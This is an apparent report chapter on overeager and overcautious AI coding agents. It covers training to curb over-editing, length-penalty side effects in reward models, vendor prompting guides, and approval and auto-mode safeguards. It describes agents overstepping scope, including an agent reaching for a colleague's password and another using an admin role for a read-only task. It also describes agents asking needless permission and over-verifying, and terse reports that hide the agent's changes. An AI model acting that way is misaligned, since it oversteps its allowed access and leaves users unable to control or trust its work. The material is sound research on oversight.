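The model that imitated exact repairs had apparently learned to reverse particular corruptions, which helped little with new ones. On new bugs, DPO passed about as many tests as reinforcement learning, but it made larger edits and lost some general coding ability. When the researchers repeated the experiment with exactly one bug per program, DPO passed only 64.0% of tests, compared with 74.5% for the untrained model and 75.3% for reinforcement learning. Its edits, however, were the smallest of the methods that generalized at all.

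Under this reward, a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one. GPT-5.5's average excess was 0.299, so its typical successful repair would earn about as much as a failure. This rule does little harm when every bug has a tiny fix, but it would work badly for a bug whose proper fix is a redesign.

The training did carry over to real Java bugs. The model's edits shrank from 52 tokens to 35 on average, while its success rate hardly changed. But that rate was only about 7%, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can repair large projects.

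### Passing tests is not enough

Training on tests alone seems to encourage over-editing. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) found that with a reward only for correctness, repairs in Python and the hardware language Verilog became more accurate but also larger as training went on. Zhan and colleagues saw the same in a four-billion-parameter model, whose average edit on the training programs grew from 3.9 lines to 8.3.

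Their results on separate test programs are less simple. The table shows the same model after several kinds of training.

| Training | Tests passed | Lines changed | Share of changed lines needed | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 15.3 | 35.8% | 30.6% |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| DPO | 51.5% | 8.7 | 40.5% | 30.6% |
| Tests and a size penalty | 53.3% | 3.7 | 58.6% | 43.3% |
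| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% |

On these programs, training on tests alone slightly reduced the number of changed lines. However, a smaller share of the changes was needed, and the model altered correct programs more often, which is better evidence of harm. When asked to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs, it changed 69% of them before this training and 81% after. The request implied there was a bug, but it did so both times, so it can't explain the increase. None of this training involved human ratings, so at least some over-editing can arise without them.

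PreciseCoder rewards edits for being needed as well as for being small. The training programs have known repairs, so the researchers can swap one part of the known repair for the model's edit in the same place and rerun the tests. If they pass, the edit fixes that fault. This gives a recall (the share of faults fixed) and a precision (the share of changed lines that were needed). The F1 score combines the two, and the total reward is

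R = ⅔ · (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) + ⅓ · F1

The method standardizes the two terms separately to avoid GRPO's scaling problem. With six attempts per task, a passing repair then always gets a larger advantage than a failing one if the weight on F1 is below 0.37.

*CROCODIL* (2026) protects correctness differently, by multiplying a score for small edits by a score for completing the task, so a small edit that achieves nothing scores zero. When Zhan and colleagues similarly multiplied test success by precision, the model passed 52.6% of tests, compared with 55.3% for PreciseCoder.

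They argue that penalizing the size of edits reduces accuracy. In their data, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points at four billion parameters and 4.6 points at nine billion. But at 27 billion, the model trained with the penalty passed slightly more tests than the one trained on tests alone (77.3% against 76.3%) and changed only 2.7 lines on average. The simpler penalty may therefore be good enough for larger models.

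PreciseCoder was trained only on single-line bugs, yet it also reduced edits by 63% to 71% on bugs that spanned several lines or needed changes across a whole project. More surprisingly, the nine-billion-parameter model's reasoning also helped stronger models. When the researchers gave it to five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of their changes that were necessary rose by 4.6 to 12.4 percentage points without further training.

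All these rewards depend on having a known repair, or at least a small one to aim for. Overeager actions are harder to penalize because nobody has a reference list of what the user would have allowed. A developer could penalize a model during training for falling into traps like those in Overeager-Bench, but the model might then learn to avoid only those traps.

### Writing the wanted behavior down

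AI companies also publish documents describing the behavior they want and use them in training. When OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended the document to guide the people who create and rate training data. Anthropic has Claude use the company's constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. A written rule can thus shape the preference data before any reward model learns from it.

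Under the Model Spec, answers should be thorough but leave out redundant or uninformative text. In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents. An agent should work within a scope agreed with the user, which can cover acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. It should also keep side effects small and tell the user about them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. One of its examples closely matches the shop owner's bug: when Claude fixes one fault, it should point out others it notices but need not fix them. It also says it is better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to get around a safeguard, which would rule out looking for a colleague's password. It recommends pausing for confirmation just before a potentially destructive action, when the delay is most likely to be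 worth it.

Written instructions can have unintended effects on what models learn, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests. A rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included rules on scope when the company reported that GPT-5.6 overstepped more than its predecessor.

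## Does correcting one habit create another?

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a controlled experiment in which a penalty on length made a small model more confident and less accurate. This is an example of the problem the paper is named after, in which a developer removes one bias from the reward and training exploits another instead. The paper also proves that the usual tests of reward models can't detect this substitution. Some released models now write too little, which may be a similar overcorrection, but their developers haven't shown what caused it.

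### How the side effect arises

Suppose a reward model gives extra points for long answers, bulleted lists and a confident tone, and a developer removes the points for length. Lists and a confident tone still earn points, so the policy can start using them more.

Surface features such as length and confidence also overlap. If a coding agent tells the shop owner "I haven't checked the February figures", that caveat makes the report longer and less confident. A policy that saves words by dropping caveats will sound more certain. The reward model is unlikely to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that current reward models give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt.

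Flattery is also linked to shorter replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes 14,375 replies by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other Reddit users had judged all of these people to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward for brevity could therefore favor replies that side with the user.

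### A length penalty that backfired

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, with GRPO on a public set of prompts. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model minus a charge for length:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (tokens in y) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each value, with different random seeds. At λ = 8, a ten-token caveat lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap would be the same if 69% of raters preferred the answer without the caveat.

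| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The penalty also had no significant effect on sycophancy, despite the link between length and flattery.

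RLHF without the penalty (λ = 0) left the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. It was a poor trade, because the penalty made answers 17% shorter but led the model to get 15 more questions wrong out of every 100.

The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the errors. A model trained to be brief may leave out intermediate facts that would have helped it reach the right answer. That would also explain why MMLU accuracy held steady, since answering a multiple-choice question takes few words.

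One way to find out would be to repeat the training after also correcting the reward model's bias against expressions of uncertainty. After Fein and colleagues applied their method for correcting this bias, reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had not. If accuracy still fell after training with this correction, brevity would be the more likely cause.

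The choice of reward model also limits what the result shows. In Fein and colleagues' tests, this Skywork model scored longer answers to the same prompt only slightly higher and gave lower scores to correct math answers when they were verbose. It had little length bias to remove, so the penalty may have created a new bias toward short answers. The experiment is good evidence against a blunt length penalty, but weaker evidence against methods that first estimate how large the bias is.

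### Why a fixed test set can't detect it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, checking whether its scores still rise with length and whether it still picks the better answer. RewardBench and RM-Bench both work this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a real fix from a bias that has shifted to another trait, even if the set has perfect quality labels.

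A simplified version of the proof uses accuracy, which the developer wants, and two surface features, length and confidence. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, each measured in standard deviations, and the correction subtracts length from that score.

The correction appears completely successful in the fixed test set, where the three features are unrelated. The score no longer correlates with length, and its correlation with accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

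But training starts from a particular model, and in that model's own answers the features may be related. If they follow bell curves, the optimal policy's average for feature j differs from the starting model's by

m_j = (1/β) · Σ_k w_k · ρ_jk

Here w_k is the weight of feature k in the reward, and ρ_jk is the correlation between features j and k in the starting model's answers (1 when j = k). A feature can rise because it is rewarded directly or because it tends to accompany another rewarded feature.

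The correction lowers the weight on length from 1 to 0. This changes confidence by −ρ(length, confidence)/β and accuracy by −ρ(length, accuracy)/β. The table shows the effect on four starting models when β is 1.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
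| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one standard deviation in all four cases, and the fixed test set gives the same result in each because its responses and their scores don't depend on the starting model. Model C resembles the Llama experiment in that its longer answers were more accurate and less confident, so shortening them did harm by lowering accuracy and raising confidence.

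The formula also suggests that the idea of pressure moving from one feature to another is too simple. The reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction, and it has no effect on how much confidence changes. Confidence rises in models B and C because the reward for length had been holding it down. A penalty strong enough to give length a negative weight would raise confidence above its starting level, even if the reward model gave confidence no weight.

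The proof relies on test responses that don't come from the starting model. If they do, a researcher who knows β can estimate the trained policy's behavior by giving more weight to the responses that training would favor. This works badly when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes.

### A correction can also weaken the whole reward

A correction can also weaken preferences it wasn't meant to change, and tests that measure only rankings miss this effect. Suppose a correction halves every score. The reward model still ranks all responses in the same order, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the optimal policy wrote the longer of two equally good answers 88% of the time. With the scores halved, it does so 73% of the time. This makes the policy less verbose, but it also weakens its preference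 for correct answers.

The choice of test set can also change the correction. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward fell and then rose as answers got longer. A correction estimated on answers of average length lowered true quality by 0.10, while one estimated by the same method on much shorter answers raised it by 0.14. The reward model and starting policy were the same in both cases.

Evidence from real training also suggests that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produces. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO.

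The researchers then re-examined Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which subtracts the average score for answers of a given length. On everyday requests, with answers to all prompts pooled, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it left all four newer reward models favoring shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On math problems, it left all five reward models favoring longer answers.

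When the researchers used calibrated scores to choose the best of several answers, the length-corrected win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. With one reward model, accuracy on math fell by 3.6 percentage points. A near-zero pooled correlation is therefore not enough to call calibration a success. These results don't show that calibration generally fails, since Huang and colleagues had found a clear improvement when they used their method to choose training pairs for DPO.

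### What the researchers recommend measuring

The main recommendation is to optimize one policy against the corrected reward and another against the original, then compare their answers. The optimization can be a short run of reinforcement learning. An alternative that uses less compute is to sample many answers from a fixed model and keep the one with the highest score.

Developers should then report the change in quality alongside changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, because the result can depend on which one is used. They should also publish the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, so that readers can see whether the scale of the scores changed.

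If quality falls, the paper suggests applying only part of the correction, say a quarter, then half, then three quarters. If quality improves at any of these strengths, the full correction was too strong. If it never does, the correction has probably removed something useful, such as credit for necessary detail.

The paper proves that these measurements can distinguish the four outcomes in the table. That proof is much less surprising than the first, because the paper defines the outcomes by the same quantities it recommends measuring. The practical difficulty is measuring quality. Most requests to a chatbot don't have known answers as trivia questions do, and an LLM judge may share the reward model's biases. The researchers therefore recommend a judge that doesn't use the same criteria as the reward.

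Even a thorough test can rule out side effects only on the features it measures. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also respond to the order of the answer options and to how closely a response resembles a particular language model's style. Their method largely removed the biases involving length, doubt and answer order, but not sycophancy or sensitivity to style.

### None of 30 published methods passes

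The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to establish that a correction had worked without a side effect. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. These include papers by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, where balancing the data by length was one of the corrections that failed. Another 12 trained or selected with the corrected reward and found an improvement, but didn't report the effect on a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the correction affected a policy's quality.

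None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence, although a length penalty can reward a model for dropping its caveats.

The survey doesn't show that the 30 methods displace biases. The 12 with improvements may well be real fixes, but nobody has checked for the side effects. Most of the works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard.

No one seems to have published a critique or independent replication of the Llama experiment. Fein and colleagues' work supports parts of the argument but isn't independent, because Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein worked on both papers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier signs of the same problem. Miao and colleagues, for example, found in 2025 that a model kept exploiting its reward after a length penalty. A 2023 study of image recognition found that when researchers stopped a model from relying on one misleading cue, it relied more on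 others.

The theory covers a single prompt and a single response, and the experiment tested short answers. It is an open question whether penalizing an agent's edits or steps has similar side effects. An agent penalized for every changed line might, for instance, stop adding tests or leave part of a bug unfixed.

### Released models that say too little

OpenAI designed GPT-5.1 to use far fewer tokens than GPT-5 on easy requests. Its *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that the model can be "excessively concise" and give incomplete answers, and that it may end long agent tasks before reaching a full solution. The guide also warns that the model is occasionally verbose.

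Anthropic describes a similar change between two of its models in its guides. It says Claude Fable 5 can elaborate more than a task requires, especially at high effort settings. The model may discuss options it won't pursue, explain the cause of a bug at length, or add comments that restate the next line of code.

Its successor can say too little. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the newer model writes fewer updates during long tasks, particularly at higher effort. Users may see nothing for several minutes, then get a final message that covers only the last step. The shop owner could read that the tests pass without learning which files the agent changed.

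Formatting has changed in the same direction. Earlier Claude models overused bullet points and bold text, while Fable 5.1 sometimes uses too little structure for the content. Its prose can also be denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks, which may make an answer harder to read but no shorter.

Claude Fable 5.2 still sometimes gives few updates, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. It may also start using tools without telling the user what it is about to do.

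Fable 5.1 can do too much on some tasks and too little on others. When building open-ended features, it sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more test files than the change warrants. On other long tasks, it stops early or asks permission for a step the user already requested. A single setting for how much the model does could not fix both problems.

These guides describe behavior but don't show that a length correction caused it. Neither company has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without such a correction. The models also differ from their predecessors in many other ways, so brevity could be a side effect of an unrelated change.

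Some of the silence comes from the software around the model. By default, Anthropic's developer interface returns Fable 5.1's progress notes empty, so a user may see nothing even when the model has written an update. Some developers also told earlier, chattier models to save all their findings for the final response. If they keep that instruction for Fable 5.1, it suppresses updates that were already scarce.

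## What can prompts, settings and permissions correct after training?

According to the AI companies' guides, developers can correct much of a model's wordiness, unrequested work and needless checking without retraining it. They can use settings to change how much the model thinks or writes, prompts to tell it how to do the work, and permissions to control which actions it can take without approval. The guides contain few measurements, and most of those come from the companies' unpublished internal tests.

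### Settings for thinking and for writing

Anthropic's main setting, effort, has up to five levels, from low to max. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) described effort as a way for businesses to balance cost against capability. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a model at a lower level thinks less and makes fewer, shorter tool calls. The level is a signal rather than a fixed budget, so a model at low effort may still think at length about a hard problem.

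Anthropic reports that lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's replies and barely changes the length of replies from the newer Claude Fable 5.2, even though the setting is meant to affect all of a model's output, including the visible reply. If the shop owner's agent writes a six-hundred-word report on a one-line fix, lowering the effort would probably leave a long report with less reasoning behind it. Anthropic advises developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt instead.

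Prompts are less dependable for reducing how much a model thinks. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to answer without deliberating didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, so the company recommends lowering the effort setting.

OpenAI offers one setting for reasoning effort and, since GPT-5, another for verbosity, which affects the length of the final answer. Even these two settings may not be enough. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, Cursor found that the model wrote too many status updates and summaries, but that its code was so terse it used single-letter variable names. Cursor set verbosity to low and added an instruction to write code in a fuller, more readable style.

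Lower effort can also remove useful work. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it runs at low effort with long agent prompts. But more effort isn't always useful. When The Product Compass, a newsletter, gave Claude Fable 5 a hard math puzzle, the model solved it at every effort level. At higher levels, it spent the extra time re-checking and adding caveats. Since the model never failed, the test can't show whether extra effort prevents mistakes on harder puzzles.

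### Prompts for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 recommends corrections for several habits, including starting too many subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent assigns to parts of a task.

| Habit | Recommended correction |
|---|---|
| Long replies | Ask for brief answers with short caveats, and for a summary unless the user wants an in-depth explanation |
| Constant narration | Ask for one sentence at the start, then updates only for important findings or changes of direction, and a final message that begins with the result |
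| Padded documents | Ask for a length that suits the task, without filler sections or repeated summaries |
| Expanding the task | Ask for what the user requested and no more; the model can mention a better approach in a sentence, then continue as asked |
| Over-verification | Delete instructions to verify the work, and remove extra checking steps from the harness |
| Needless subagents | Allow them only for large, independent pieces of work and never for double-checking, and cap their number |

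Over-verification is the only habit in the table that developers are told to correct by deleting instructions. Opus 5 checks its work without being asked, so an instruction to verify makes it check twice. Anthropic reports that removing such instructions saves tokens without reducing quality. This fits Weinberger and Hozez's results with prompts that demanded unusual certainty.

The advice to delete these instructions doesn't apply to every model. For its other current models, Anthropic still recommends asking for a final check against stated criteria, because this reliably catches errors. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends having separate subagents check the work at regular intervals, which the Opus 5 guide advises against. A developer who switches models may therefore have to reverse an instruction that used to help.

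The best evidence on whether prompts can keep a model within the scope of its task comes from Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic told the model to report unrelated bugs instead of fixing them, to build for only one reading of an ambiguous task, and to add permanent tests only if the task asked for them or the project already kept tests for that kind of change. Unrequested additions and test code fell substantially, with no measurable change in task success. Anthropic gives no figures, but the result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' independent finding that models asked to preserve the original code made smaller repairs without losing accuracy.

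Anthropic found that a short request for brevity worked as well on Fable 5 as listing every wordy habit. It recommends telling the model to leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, but to avoid compressing its sentences into fragments and abbreviations.

A request for brevity could, however, make a model drop important caveats, as a length penalty during training can. To address this, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* has developers tell the model to keep the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next step, and to cut introductions, repetition and reassurance first. A penalty on every token applies to important caveats and repetition alike. Neither company has published a test of whether its brevity prompts make models sound more certain or become less accurate.

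### Limits on how much GPT-5 searches

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 focuses more on agents that gather too much information before they act. A developer can lower the reasoning effort and also give the agent a rule for when to stop searching. In OpenAI's example, the agent stops when it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70% of the top search results point to the same place. If the results conflict, it runs one more round of searches and then proceeds.

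A stricter option is a budget, such as a maximum of two tool calls. If the agent needs longer, it tells the user what it has found and which questions remain, and continues if the user agrees. OpenAI suggests pairing a limit like this with permission to proceed while uncertain, for example by asking for a quick answer "even if it might not be fully correct". Without that permission, the instruction to stop looking would conflict with an at least implicit instruction to be sure.

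In the shop, two calls are enough to open the faulty function and its test. But if the last day were missing because another file supplied the wrong dates, the agent would run out of calls before finding the cause and have to interrupt the owner or guess. Guessing may be fine for a chart on an internal web page, but not for a total that goes into a tax return.

Most of Anthropic's corrections for Opus 5 describe what the user should receive, while these limits on GPT-5 restrict how the agent works. A harness can easily count tool calls, whereas someone has to judge whether a document is padded. But a fixed budget allows the same number of calls for an easy bug as for a hard one.

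### Why the recommended prompts became shorter

By mid-2026, both companies were advising developers to remove instructions. In 2025, OpenAI still recommended prompts that told agents to keep going and detailed rules for searching. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts often spelled out every step because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but that those steps could hinder GPT-5.5. OpenAI advised developers to describe the result they wanted and use words such as "always" and "never" only for rules with no exceptions. It still recommended asking the model to run relevant tests after a change.

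According to the guide to GPT-5.6, shorter system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents. They also cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to test the change on their own tasks.

Vaughan's *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) goes further and tells developers who still use GPT-5.5-era instructions that they are "actively degrading" their results. The published evidence doesn't support such a general claim. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it sampled, what the prompts contained, or whether the gain in scores is in percentage points. Its advice also combines several changes, including removing repeated instructions, cutting examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the gain could come from any of them.

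The drop in tokens also doesn't show how much less the agents wrote or checked. An agent's harness normally resends the system prompt at every step. If the total includes those tokens, a shorter prompt would reduce it even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In the old prompt, Anthropic told the model to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. This kept older models from adding incorrect comments, but it was wrong for complicated code that needed a longer explanation. Anthropic now tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

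Anthropic kept the instructions for verification and code review but moved them into skills, which are files that the agent opens only when it needs them. An agent fixing the shop's loop no longer has to read a full procedure for reviewing code.

Shorter prompts may also help because they contain fewer contradictions. Anthropic found requests that told Claude both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so. OpenAI had reported the same problem with GPT-5, which spent reasoning tokens trying to reconcile conflicting rules. In OpenAI's example, a medical scheduling prompt prohibited booking without the patient's consent, then told the model to assign urgent cases a slot without contacting the patient.

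Despite Anthropic's result, the deleted rules may have affected overeager behavior. Ordinary coding evaluations can miss this behavior, and the company doesn't say whether its evaluations measured it.

The advice still allows some detailed instructions, since Anthropic's scope instruction for Fable 5.1 is a full paragraph. OpenAI suggests keeping guidance that corrects a measured problem or states a real product requirement. It recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests after each change.

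### Which habits survived training?

These guides also indicate which habits remain in finished models, because a company has little reason to publish a correction for a problem that training has already solved. But they rarely give rates, so a habit they mention could affect many users or only a few. For scale, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, but still at low absolute rates.

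For GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore recommends clear limits on what the model may do. GPT-6 Astra may need the opposite correction. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask questions, so it can stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. OpenAI recommends prompting it to favor action and to treat requests such as "can you…" as instructions to do the work.

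Over-verification also persists in Astra, which tends to test coding work thoroughly and on small tasks may run broader tests than the change needs. OpenAI recommends telling it to run the appropriate tests and then move on, unless a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies more. OpenAI also advises against writing new tests for minor, reversible changes when the tests would only mirror the code.

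Old instructions can be a hidden cause of these habits. Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in skills and project files, and an unclear one may make it pause unnecessarily. OpenAI suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the line that caused the pause. A developer can then correct that instruction instead of adding another to counteract it.

Newer Claude models evidently still need correcting too, sometimes for doing too much and sometimes for doing too little. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for or makes a backup copy of the code as a precaution. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists finishing long tasks, approvals, delegation to subagents and "caution that builds up" among the topics that may need attention.

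### Which actions need approval?

Both companies recommend letting agents take local, reversible actions freely but requiring approval for actions that are destructive or affect other people. Anthropic's sample prompt lets an agent edit files and run tests, but requires confirmation before it deletes files, drops database tables, overwrites shared code or posts a message.

OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 also depends on the request. If the user asks for a diagnosis, the agent should report what it finds and change nothing. If the user asks for a fix, it may make local changes within the scope of the request and run harmless tests. It must get confirmation before making purchases, taking destructive actions, changing outside systems or significantly expanding the task. OpenAI advises stating each rule only once, because repeating "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected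 steps.

When an agent asks for approval also matters. For Astra, OpenAI recommends that the agent first finish all the work it is already authorized to do. For example, it would prepare a complete website before asking to publish it, so that the user approves something concrete and approval is the last step.

A rule in a prompt doesn't physically prevent an action. Anthropic says this about its recommended instructions for handling payments, and advises having a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. The harness can enforce that approval requirement even if the model ignores the prompt.

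But people are poor at reviewing a long series of requests. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. The 97% alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the individual commands were probably safe.

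Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the low rate early in the session suggests that fewer requests alone wouldn't make people reliable reviewers.

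As with checks, an approval request is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the interruption. Suppose 1% of an agent's deletions are mistakes, each mistake takes ten hours to repair, and answering a request takes 30 seconds. A user who caught every mistake would save an average of six minutes of repair time per request. A user who caught 13.6% of them, the testers' overall rate, would save 49 seconds, so asking would still be worthwhile. At 5%, the saving would be 18 seconds, less than the time spent answering.

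For an edit that takes two minutes to undo, the saving at 13.6% is less than a fifth of a second. Asking about such edits wastes time and may leave the user less attentive when the agent asks to delete something.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code. The check blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

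In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check blocked the action because it went far beyond the request.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the sample contained only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

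### The corrections applied to the one-line bug

The shop owner could prevent several of the habits with a more precise request: "Fix the loop that leaves out the last day, change nothing else, run the existing test once, and tell me the result in two sentences." For small, clear fixes like this, Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends asking Claude to make the change without writing a plan first.

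If the agent still spends a long time reasoning about the "+ 1", the owner can lower its effort setting. If it runs the passing test again, the owner can check the project's files for an old instruction to verify everything, and remove it. Neither change would reliably shorten the report.

The request to change nothing else should discourage the agent from upgrading a library or rewriting the function. An approval rule is unlikely to stop a rewrite, because such a rule allows edits to local files. But the harness should block the agent from deleting the old backup or publishing the code until the owner agrees.

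Suppose the comment next to the loop says the figures for the last day arrive late. Under Anthropic's scope instructions, the agent should ask when different readings would lead to materially different work, as they would here. But if the developer has also told the agent that nobody is available to answer questions, the agent may guess instead. Anthropic acknowledges that its prompt for autonomous work can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

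If the database rejects the agent's password, an instruction to report obstacles may keep the agent from looking for a colleague's password. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, is safer because it can put the colleague's files out of reach. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs, including the test database.
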